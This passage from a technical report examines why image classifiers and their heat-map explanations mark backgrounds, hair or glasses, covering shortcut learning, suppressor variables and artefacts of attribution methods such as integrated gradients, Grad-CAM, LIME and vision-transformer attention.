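The average effect of changing backgrounds can hide large differences between objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used half of 40 classifiers to find the hardest pairing of eight objects with eight backgrounds. On new photographs, 14 classifiers from the other half scored 43.7% on that pairing and 50.3% on random ones. These 14 had passed a check in which Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Among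 the classifiers used to find the pairing, scores for aeroplanes were 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, while no background lowered scores for dogs by more than about 2 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise reports that the same classes tend to be vulnerable across many versions of CLIP, which suggests that the training data matters more than any one design.

More training data has not stopped models from relying on the background either. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), Kuhn, Serra and colleagues trained three vision-language encoders on about 92 million captioned pictures. The best encoder's accuracy fell from 91.0% with same-class backgrounds to 79.8% with random ones, a gap within the range that Xiao and colleagues found in 2020. According to *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), transformers that build on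 DINOv2, a popular pre-trained model, have a larger gap than standard networks trained on ImageNet alone. In *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), moving birds from their usual type of background to another lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons across several CLIP-type encoders.

Models that answer questions about pictures also make the mistake of reporting objects that are not there. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked five such models whether an object was present in photographs with and without its usual surroundings. The table gives their results for two of the models on everyday photographs.

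| Model | Finds the object, usual surroundings | Finds it without them | Reports an absent object, usual surroundings | Reports it without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

These gaps are probably near the upper end, because the team tried up to 32 possible cues for each object and reported the one with the largest effect. They also compared different photographs instead of editing one, so objects without their usual surroundings may have been harder to see for other reasons. In a more direct test, they deleted the object's patches before three of the models processed the picture. On everyday photographs, the models still reported the object in 35 to 40% of cases when the usual cue was present and in 15 to 16% when it was absent. Telling the models which cues to distrust did not reliably help.

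*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading cues and also found that the models often relied on them. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a system that picks a feature a model may rely on, generates pictures with and without it, and compares the model's scores. They found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

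As of late 2026, the vision models that researchers have tested still commonly depend on background, although the object usually contributes more. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, so their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. The findings also may not fully carry over to the faces in this report, because none of these experiments swapped a face's hair, glasses or background while keeping its expression the same.

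### When hair, glasses or background are proper evidence

Other supposed nuisances can be proper evidence too, as grey hair is for age. Software that checks identity photographs for flash reflections has to examine the glasses, and a classifier that grades hair loss has to examine the hair.

Even for a single model, the verdict can depend on the purpose. Rasmussen and colleagues wanted to know what faces reveal about ideology, so collars contaminated their result. They also worried that employers might infer an applicant's politics from a photograph. Employers would see the collar too, so the 65% figure is more relevant to that concern, if the difference is real.

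Context can also help when the main object is unclear. Xiao and colleagues note that people use backgrounds too, and may be unable to identify a blurred object without one. *ContextShift* (2026) reports that object detectors perform best when object and background are moderately compatible and get worse as compatibility becomes very low or very high, so a more typical setting does not always help. In skin images, Bissoto and colleagues believe that the skin around a lesion may hold genuine diagnostic information. Some of the 5 points lost by averaging the background could therefore come from removing useful evidence.

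Conversely, a sign that doctors trust can be unreliable in a photograph. Dermatologists consider a lesion's size, but the photographs in these collections have no common scale, so a lesion may fill the frame only because the camera was close.

Relying on a real association may still cause a model to make mistakes. Pedestrians use crosswalks, so a pedestrian detector that takes crosswalks into account may be right more often on average, but it may also be more likely to miss a person who steps into the road somewhere else.

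## Can the background help a model without being related to the answer?

Pillows and crosswalks help a model because they tend to appear with the label. A background unrelated to the label can also help, by showing how strong the light was. The wall in the first hospital example was a suppressor variable of this kind.

Suppose a network has to tell from photographs whether patients have turned pale. Let z be +1 for a pale patient and −1 for one with normal colour, with equal numbers of both. The light varies from room to room, and d is its deviation from the average. Pale skin reflects more light, so the brightness of the cheek is x₁ = z + d. The brightness of the backdrop depends only on the light, so x₂ = d. Both values are measured relative to an average, so zero means average brightness.

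The best rule is x₁ − x₂. Subtracting the backdrop removes the lighting and leaves z, so the rule is always right. A network given only the backdrop would be right half the time, because x₂ carries no information about z. A network given only the cheek would be right in 63% of photographs if d follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.

The table shows the same pale patient in three rooms, with relevance from gradient times input.

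| Light d | Cheek x₁ | Backdrop x₂ | Relevance of cheek | Relevance of backdrop | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (bright) | 4 | 3 | +4 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 (average) | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 (dark) | −2 | −3 | −2 | +3 | 1 |

In the dark room, a map of positive relevance would mark the backdrop and leave the cheek blank. The cheek's inside share would be 0/3, even though the model makes no mistakes and has learned no shortcut.

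The basic rule of LRP gives the same scores. So do LIME and integrated gradients, if LIME's grey patches and the baseline for integrated gradients have average brightness. With a black baseline 10 units below average, integrated gradients give the cheek +8 and the backdrop −7, so the red moves to the cheek although the model and the photograph are the same.

### Which methods mark a suppressor

The argument comes from a 2014 article on brain imaging, in which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed that the weights of a linear model can highlight inputs unrelated to what it predicts. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, derives what common explanation methods do in a more general version, where the two inputs may share only part of their noise. The best weights are then

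w₁ = α and w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of that noise, and α is a scaling factor. If c is zero, the second input does not help and gets no weight. In the cheek example, c is 1 and the noise is equally strong in both inputs, so the weights are equal and opposite.

The suppressor can even have the larger weight. If the backdrop is a dark cloth that shows only a third of the change in light, the best rule becomes x₁ − 3x₂. Ranking the inputs by weight would then put the cloth first, so keeping only the top-ranked inputs would not remove it.

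| How the method works | Methods | Does the suppressor get relevance? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses derivatives or passes relevance backwards | Gradient, LRP, integrated gradients | yes |
| Changes inputs and observes the output | LIME, pixel flipping, permutation importance, counterfactuals | yes |
| Averages over subsets of inputs | Shapley values of the model's expected output | yes |
| Relates each input to the output across the training data | Pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, FIRM | no |

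Pixel flipping works like the masking tests of faithfulness described earlier. The 2023 paper has no separate derivation for Grad-CAM.

Pattern, the simplest method in the last row, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the cheek example, the output is z, which has a covariance of 1 with the cheek and 0 with the backdrop, so the backdrop gets no relevance in any of the three rooms. But Pattern produces a single map for the whole model, so it cannot show that the dark room needed a large correction and the average room needed none.

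Shapley values that are "true to the data" mark the backdrop as relevant. In the dark room, a cheek brightness of −2 on its own makes pallor slightly less likely, lowering the expected z to −0.22. The backdrop on its own leaves the expected z at 0, and the two together raise it to 1. An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second, so the cheek gets (−0.22 + 1)/2 = 0.39 and the backdrop gets (0 + 1.22)/2 = 0.61.

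### Tests on constructed pictures

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested this on pictures in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varied at random like the light described above, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to help remove the distractor from the upper left, although nothing in the upper right was related to the class. Further noise covered the whole picture.

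The team scored each method by its AUC for ranking signal pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance. When the signal was strong enough for almost perfect classification, LIME and permutation importance still scored only about 0.6. LRP did moderately well, as did SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The four methods in the last row of the table came close to 1. In the dataset the paper illustrates, LRP gave much less relevance to the lower left corner, which held signal and no distractor, than to the upper right.

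This benchmark is not neutral, because it counts relevance in the upper right as an error even though the classifier does use those pixels. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which scored best, produced nearly the same map for a single picture as for the whole dataset, and it barely resembled the picture. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

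Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) used larger pictures and harder tasks in *XAI-TRIS*. Their models had to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 64-by-64-pixel images, against plain noise, smoothed noise or real photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels then share their noise, so a pixel beside the block helps a model estimate the noise on the block itself. The researchers combined four tasks with three backgrounds to make 12 datasets of 40,000 pictures each. They applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of model, whose average accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 100%.

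The maps were usually worse with smoothed noise than with plain noise, although the paper shows these scores only as charts. The drop was clearest in the share of relevance that fell on the block when the blocks could move and turn. With smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the model beat nearly all the methods in that task and one other.

The maps may have become worse partly because the blocks were weaker, not only because of suppressors. The team adjusted the strength of the blocks to keep accuracy above 80%, and in the task with moving blocks it gave them a weight of 0.575 against plain noise but 0.375 against smoothed noise.

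PatternNet and PatternAttribution also did worse when the blocks moved. This matters for faces, which are rarely in exactly the same place in different photographs. Haufe and colleagues report that two newer related methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, do better on nonlinear data.

### Should relevance require a link to the label?

Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to give an input significant relevance only if it is statistically associated with the label, a rule they call the statistical association property. They consider this necessary for finding faults in a model, discovering new associations or deciding what to change in the world. For example, a hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex because sex predicts the label, or because the model is subtracting the effect of sex from another input. In the second case, removing sex from the inputs could make the decisions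 depend more on it.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should show whatever the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which predates the rule, gives the clearest case for this view. It compares two kinds of Shapley value on a model trained to predict loan defaults, using each kind to rank an applicant's inputs and replace up to ten of them with their averages. The ranking that was true to the model lowered the predicted risk far more than the one that was true to the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that true-to-the-model scores can show which of two correlated inputs a model depends on, which helps with debugging.

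The loan test measured only the model's output. It doesn't show that the applicants would have become more likely to repay.

In the cheek example, the second view is right about the dark room. Replacing the backdrop with one of average brightness lowers the output from 1 to −2, so the network misses the pale patient. The network would also fail if the hospital painted its walls darker. With average light, a wall 3 units darker and a patient of normal colour, the output is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the network wrongly classifies the patient as pale. A map that left the backdrop blank would hide this weakness.

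Haufe's group is right that people are likely to misread the map. A score of +3 on a dark backdrop looks like evidence that dark backdrops go with pale patients, which is false. But removing the backdrop because it is unrelated to paleness would cut the network's accuracy from 100% to 63%, even after retraining it on the cheek alone.

Showing the background is therefore better for checking a model, as long as the reader knows that a region can be marked relevant without being related to the label. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find every input a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence the output can help with debugging, but object that changing one input at a time creates unrealistic data.

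The rule has a problem when the label depends on a combination of pixels. In one task in *XAI-TRIS*, every picture contains both blocks, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether the two match. Each block is bright in half the pictures in each class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Applied strictly to single pixels, the rule would forbid marking any pixel as relevant, although the networks solved this task almost perfectly. The benchmark avoids the problem by defining the block pixels as important.

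Real backdrops are also probably at least slightly related to the label. If pale patients more often lie in dim rooms, for example, the backdrop is weakly informative, but the model still uses it mainly to correct for lighting. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* acknowledges that it is unclear how much relevance such an input should receive.

As a compromise, Wilming and colleagues propose keeping only the inputs that an ordinary method marks and that are also associated with the label. In the dark room, this would leave a map of positive relevance empty, because the cheek has negative relevance and the backdrop isn't associated with the label.

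### Using knowledge of causes

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) try to satisfy the rule without judging each input in isolation. Their version of Shapley values measures how much an input changes the expected label after someone sets some of the other inputs by hand, cutting them off from their usual causes.

The main example is a blood test for diabetes in a patient who has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading, but a single breakfast does not affect whether the patient has diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values give a large breakfast negative relevance because it offers another explanation for a high reading. A reader could conclude that large breakfasts protect against diabetes. The causal version of Shapley values gives breakfast zero relevance and credits its help to the glucose reading.

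The same calculation works for the cheek if x₂ stands for the light itself, which acts on the cheek. Setting the cheek's brightness by hand, for instance with make-up, makes it independent of both pallor and light. The backdrop then adds nothing and scores zero. The cheek scores 0.39, the average of −0.22 on its own and 1 with the light set. The scores no longer add up to the output of 1.

This result depends on the assumed causes. If a lamp outside the picture lights both the wall and the cheek, repainting the wall doesn't change the light on the cheek. The formula then gives the cheek −0.22 in the same photograph. Martin and Haufe exclude this case by assuming that no hidden cause affects several inputs, but the lamp is often outside the photograph.

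They also acknowledge that the causal structure is usually unknown and that the number of input combinations grows too quickly for large problems. The method also needs inputs with a fixed meaning, but the same pixel may show a cheek in one photograph and a wall in another. They tested the method on simulated data and on measurements of eight proteins, but not on images.

### Evidence from real photographs

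The evidence that explanations mark suppressors as relevant comes almost entirely from formulas and constructed pictures. Haufe and colleagues name lighting, weather and objects in front of the target as possible suppressors in photographs. Hair could provide a brightness reference, as a wall does, and glare on glasses could show where a lamp is. No study found for this report tests either idea or measures suppression in photographs of faces.

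The closest test used photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a translucent watermark to half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures, so the watermark was unrelated to the label but could help a network clean up the pixels underneath. They trained other networks on pictures without watermarks, then compared five attribution methods on the same test pictures.

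With all five methods, networks trained with the watermark showed less relevance on it than networks trained without it, the opposite of what would be expected if suppression were the main cause. A second experiment, which changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, also found no notable sign of suppression. Relevance on the watermark depended far more on whether a test picture contained it than on how the network had been trained, which suggests that the explanation methods themselves are responsible.

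The experiment had no separate check that the networks subtracted the watermark, so they may have learned to ignore it instead. They performed about equally well whether half the test pictures had the watermark (AUC 88.6%) or none did (89.2%). Clark and colleagues conclude that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark only for suppression would be unnecessary and might make it less accurate.

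## When does the explanation method put relevance in the wrong place?

Sometimes a heat map marks a region that the network doesn't use. This is a method artefact, a by-product of how the explanation method works. Clark and colleagues suspected one in their watermark experiment, because the watermark attracted relevance even in networks trained without it. Depending on the method, artefacts tend to appear on bright spots, sharp edges, plain walls or whatever is next to the eyes.

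### Bright glare and dark hair

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), glare on a pair of glasses measures 0.95, and dark hair measures 0.05. If the gradient is 1 for both pixels along the whole path, their relevance depends only on the baseline.

| Baseline | Relevance of glare | Relevance of dark hair |
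|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 | 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 |
| White | 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 | 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 |

With a black baseline, the glare gets 19 times as much relevance as the hair, although the network is equally sensitive to both. With a white baseline, the sizes reverse, and both scores are negative because both pixels are darker than the baseline. Each score correctly measures the effect of changing a pixel from the baseline colour, but strong red on the glare doesn't mean that the network relies more on reflections than on hair. A black baseline gives more relevance to glare, pale walls and light clothing, and less to dark hair, pupils and dark frames. Gradient times input has the same bias.

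Kapishnikov and colleagues show that, in a photograph of a black beetle, integrated gradients with a black baseline left the middle of the insect blank and marked bright pixels in the background. They therefore use a black and a white baseline together. A pixel's distances from the two always add up to 1, so pixels of any brightness can be marked as relevant.

That guarantee applies to the size of the distances but not to the final scores, because the two maps can cancel when added. In the example above, the sum is 0.90 for the glare, −0.90 for the hair and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for a mid-grey pixel. In a real network the gradients differ between the two paths, so the maps probably seldom cancel completely.

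To compare baselines, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred photographs, restored the pixels that each map ranked highest, and scored how quickly the network recovered its prediction. For a ResNet-50 network, restoring pixels in random order scored 0.445, the black baseline 0.515, black and white together 0.575, and four random baselines 0.623. Adding the white baseline raised the score by 0.060, nearly as much as the 0.070 by which the black baseline alone beat random order.

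In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) tested several baselines on faces. Their network assigned 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" or "black hair", to celebrity photographs. For "black hair", methods with a black baseline did not mark the black pixels as relevant, although these were the best evidence for the label.

Their own method, IG², makes a new baseline for every photograph. It changes the photograph step by step so that the network's internal representation moves towards that of a reference face without the label, then adds up the gradients along this route. The table shows each method's AUC for ranking pixels in the label's region, as marked by a face parser, above all other pixels.

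| Method | Baseline | AUC | Share of relevance in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0.748 | 0.211 |
| Integrated gradients | black | 0.705 | 0.175 |
| Guided IG | black | 0.653 | 0.225 |
| Expected IG | real faces | 0.698 | 0.189 |
| IG² | made for each photograph | 0.795 | 0.224 |

Every method put less than a quarter of its relevance in the expected region. Replacing the black baseline with real faces barely changed that share, so the black baseline can't explain most of the relevance outside the region. IG² ranked the pixels best, but its share in the region was no higher than that of Guided IG, which uses a black baseline and a different path.

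This test, like others that fix in advance where relevance should fall, would penalise a correct relevance map if the network recognised earrings partly by long hair.

### Errors from the path

The path from the baseline to the photograph can also cause errors. Kapishnikov and colleagues simulated classifiers that take only two pixels as input, in which a small change to either pixel would reverse the prediction. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels no relevance, because the relevance score depended on how the classifier behaved on inputs far from the picture.

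Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated this effect using a mathematical function with a single bump. They moved the bump in a circle around the baseline, always far from the point they were explaining. The relevance at that point still changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the point. They call such effects shadows. When the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the early part of the line consists of very dark copies of the photograph, which are unlike anything in most training sets.

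The proposed alternative, Reveal-IG, starts with random noise and narrows it until the samples lie close to the photograph. At each of 50 stages, it averages the network's response over 10 noisy samples, so a single odd image has less influence. The table gives the inside share for everyday photographs, measured with masks of the main object. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
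|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Expected gradients | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Blur-IG | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.60 | 0.55 |

For the same network and photographs, the share ranges from 0.49 to 0.61 depending only on the explanation method. Shares from studies that used different methods are therefore hard to compare.

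Murphy and Shrestha also tested faithfulness by checking whether the total relevance of a random set of pixels predicted how the model's score changed when they removed those pixels. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG got 0.080 and integrated gradients got 0.020, where 1 would be perfect. Reveal-IG did clearly better, but both results were close to zero. Reveal-IG also took 1.1 seconds per picture, compared with 0.165 seconds for integrated gradients.

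Path errors add noise across the whole picture, including the background, whereas choosing a black baseline favours one kind of face part.

### Outlines that survive in a ruined network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for artefacts by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputing the heat maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change greatly when the weights are replaced.

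Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the team randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the ranking of signed scores soon lost all resemblance to the original, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised many layers. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so part of the photograph always remains visible in their maps.

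The team found a similar effect in networks trained on shuffled labels, where maps of handwritten digits still showed the digits. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, produced maps much like those of some explanation methods. Such artefacts tend to appear at sharp contours and bright shapes. On a face, those would include the hairline, the frame of glasses and the border of a reflection.

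*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the test.<br>

When one object dominates a picture, its outline tends to appear in any saliency map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass this test, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The criticism does not undermine the principle that an explanation has to depend on the model. Kapishnikov and colleagues add that integrated gradients with black and white baselines pass the visual test on digits.

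An explanation method can pass the test because its maps change with the network, yet still put relevance in the wrong place, as Grad-CAM can.

### Cells wider than an eye

Grad-CAM needs no baseline, but its maps are coarse. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the last layer typically has a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, as Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. In a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, about the width of an eye on a face 160 pixels wide. The grid doesn't line up with the face, so a cell over the eye may also include part of a brow, a lens or a lock of hair.

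Enlarging the grid spreads the relevance further. Bilinear enlargement, a common method, blends each cell into its neighbours. If only one cell is active, and it is not at the border, its relevance covers a square 64 pixels wide and fades towards the edges. Three quarters of the relevance stays within the cell's width and three quarters within its height, so the cell keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%. Even if the network used only the eye, and the eye filled the cell exactly, 44% of the relevance would land on the surrounding parts.

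Low resolution therefore tends to spread relevance onto things next to useful features, such as glasses around the eyes or a fringe above the brows. It can't explain relevance in a far corner of the picture.

### Places that Grad-CAM marks by averaging

Grad-CAM can also mark a distant region that has no effect on the class score, because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole picture. Suppose a feature map has two cells, one on a brow and one on hair, each with an activation of 4. Raising the activation on the brow by 1 raises the class score by 1, while raising it on the hair has no effect. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 0.5 and gives both cells a relevance of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

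*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes multiplying each activation by its own gradient, without averaging the gradients. In the example, HiResCAM gives the brow 4 and the hair 0. Grad-CAM is therefore more likely to wrongly mark regions that share a visual pattern with the useful feature, as dark hair might with dark brows.

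Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer. The class score is then a constant plus the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and HiResCAM displays the terms of this sum. The proof applies to cells of the grid, so low resolution remains a problem.

In chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs, using the same network and the same scans. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) also attributes such errors to Grad-CAM's averaging step.

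People may still prefer the less faithful map. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps for everyday photographs. When the label was "person", they judged Grad-CAM more focused on the person in 65% of answers and HiResCAM in 22%.

The averaging error doesn't affect standard ResNets and DenseNets at the last convolutional layer. These networks average each feature map before the final layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of that map, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical explanations. If such an explanation marks hair, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients isn't the reason. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to put relevance in the right place.

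Domeniconi and colleagues try to sharpen the maps with RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several layers. Early layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but their maps are noisy. After the multiplication, a pixel keeps a high score only if it also scores high in the deeper layers' maps. They rated the combined maps with ARCC, a score up to 1 that combines the effect of removing pixels with the map's stability and compactness. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on 1,000 everyday photographs.

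| Network | Early layer alone | With RefineCAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ResNet18 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.15 | 0.07 |

On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, refining worsened four of the five methods tested. Both columns start from an early layer, so they don't show whether RefineCAM beats the usual Grad-CAM map from the last layer. ARCC also rewards small maps, so it would penalise a correct map of a network that uses the whole background. Because RefineCAM only multiplies, it can't restore a region that one of the layers missed.

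The team validated ARCC on images of coloured shapes against crowded backgrounds unrelated to the label, and counted all background relevance as an error. This assumption is plausible but not certain, because an unrelated background can still serve as a suppressor.

### LIME's patches

LIME gives each superpixel one score, so every pixel in it gets the same colour. Suppose a superpixel contains 300 pixels of brow and 700 of hair, and the network uses only the brow. If a face parser divides the superpixel's relevance by area, the hair receives 70% of it. This overstates the relevance of anything that shares a superpixel with a useful feature, especially if it takes up most of the superpixel.

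The patches also differ between photographs, because their borders follow colour and brightness. A brow may have its own patch in one picture and share one with the fringe in the next, even if the person's expression is the same. The relevance of hair may then change only because the borders have moved. Kapishnikov and colleagues avoid relying on one segmentation by segmenting each picture six times with different settings.

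Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often LIME's patches cross the borders of face parts. LIME scored only 0.14 to 0.26 across the four networks in the ARCC comparison by Domeniconi and colleagues, but several faults could have lowered that score, including errors caused by greying out patches. Zhuo and Ge warn that grouping pixels into superpixels makes explanations worse.

### Comparing one face with another

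Some explanations of face recognition are contrastive: they try to show what distinguishes a person from someone else. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne compared several versions of excitation backpropagation, which passes relevance backwards through a network. The ordinary version always marked the eyes and nose, whoever the other person was. The contrastive version was unstable and sometimes marked the background. Researchers developed a truncated version because of this instability.

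Subtracting one person's relevance map from another's is a likely cause. If both maps give the eyes a relevance of about 10, the subtraction leaves almost nothing there. A small difference on the wall may then dominate the map once the software rescales the colours. The error would be more likely in regions where the original relevance was weak and noisy. Williford and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 16 people but don't count how often it occurs.

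### Walls that store information about the face

A vision transformer can use information stored at a background location without using the background itself. It represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. An additional class token gathers information for the final decision. Attention weights control how much each token draws from the others, and researchers often display the class token's weights as a heat map.

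Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in the large model DINOv2 were roughly ten times as large as the rest. These outliers appeared mostly in uniform areas of the background. To find out what they contained, the team trained simple classifiers on one token at a time.

| Task for the classifier | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
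|---|---|---|
| Locate the patch in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Name the class of an everyday photograph | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Name the type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |

An outlier token on a plain wall therefore holds less information about its own position and much more about the whole picture. The network apparently reuses such tokens as storage. If an attention map of a face marks the wall, the stored information may have come from the eyes or mouth. This artefact is more likely to appear on plain walls and in empty corners than on textured hair.

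Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The outliers disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and shows how to add registers without retraining the model.

A wall marked as relevant is not necessarily where the model stores information. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main results for DINOv2 but also found outliers in some small models, whereas the original study of DINOv2 had found them only in large ones. In one version of DINOv2, bright spots in the attention map didn't coincide with unusually large tokens. In Swin, a transformer with a different layout, large tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the picture.

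Registers may not solve the whole problem either. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by how similar its token was to the class token. The highest-scoring patch fell inside the box around the object in 42.7% of pictures for a vision transformer without registers, 41.5% for one with them, and 68.4% for a ResNet.

When the team then removed the highest-scoring half of the patches from the pictures, accuracy hardly changed, but removing the lowest-scoring 70% lowered it by up to 60 points. A heat map of these scores would therefore have marked many patches that were not needed for the prediction. Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads to background tokens during training. They call this a shortcut, but it differs from the pillow in the hospital photographs because the background pixels themselves contribute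 little to the prediction.

Similarity scores and attention weights differ from pixel attribution, and gradient-based methods may avoid some of the error. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains vision-language models through the gradients of their attention maps, shows examples in which bright spots on plain backgrounds disappear. But Murphy and Shrestha measured inside shares 4 to 8 points lower for the transformer than for ResNet-50 with every method they tried. Stored information could be one reason, but the two networks also differ in their training, and the transformer may actually use the background more.

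## How can one tell why a region was marked?

A heat map that marks the wall behind a patient may look the same whether the network uses the wall as a shortcut, uses it to correct for lighting, or ignores it. Two experiments can often settle which is true, but more heat maps won't. The first is to show the network the same patients in front of other walls, and the second is to train a new classifier on the walls alone.

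### A procedure for a marked backdrop

1. Record the network's accuracy and scores on the original photographs.
2. Cut out each patient and paste them onto the backdrop of another patient with the same label. Then repeat this with backdrops from patients with the opposite label.
3. Remove the patients, train a new classifier on the backdrops, and test it on backdrops it has not seen.

The table applies these steps to three imaginary networks. The first relies on the pillow, which indicates the right label in 90% of photographs. The second judges pallor by subtracting the brightness of the background from that of the cheek. The third uses only the eyebrows, which indicate the right label in 85% of photographs, but its heat map wrongly marks the wall. The percentages show how often the prediction matches the patient's true label.

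| Network | Original backdrop | New backdrop, same label | New backdrop, opposite label | New classifier, backdrop only | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pillow | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | shortcut |
| Corrects for lighting | 100% | 59% | 59% | 50% | suppressor |
| Uses only the brows | 85% | 85% | 85% | any value | method artefact |

The pillow network's predictions follow the new backdrop, so its accuracy drops sharply only when the backdrop comes from the opposite class. The lighting network gets worse with any new backdrop. Its output becomes z + d − d′, where z is the patient's pallor, d is the light in the room, and d′ is the light in the other room. If d and d′ each have a standard deviation of 3, d − d′ has a standard deviation of 4.2, and the output has the right sign only 59% of the time.

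The backdrop-only classifier can't by itself show that the original network takes a shortcut. In the hospital with the pillows, it would score 90% even if the original network used only the brows.

A change to the image can also affect the network without changing its accuracy. A new wall might lower the score for "pain" from 0.95 to 0.70 but leave the label the same. "Nothing changes" should therefore mean that the scores barely move.

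Real networks often give mixed results. The ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues tested lost 14 percentage points of accuracy with same-class backdrops and 6 more with random ones. The 6-point drop indicates a shortcut, but the 14-point drop could come from lost lighting information or from the marks that pasting leaves. Choosing new backdrops as bright as the old ones would help to separate these two causes. The imaginary network that relies on lighting would return to 100%, whereas a network confused by cut edges would still do badly.

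Results should also be broken down by type of image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that attribution-based audits can miss shortcuts that change location or appear only in some images. For example, if a model relies on pillows only in images from one ward, an average over the whole hospital could hide this.

### Pictures unlike the training data

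Many researchers cover a region instead of swapping it, which can mislead them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 then labelled a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. With half of each picture blacked out, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares.

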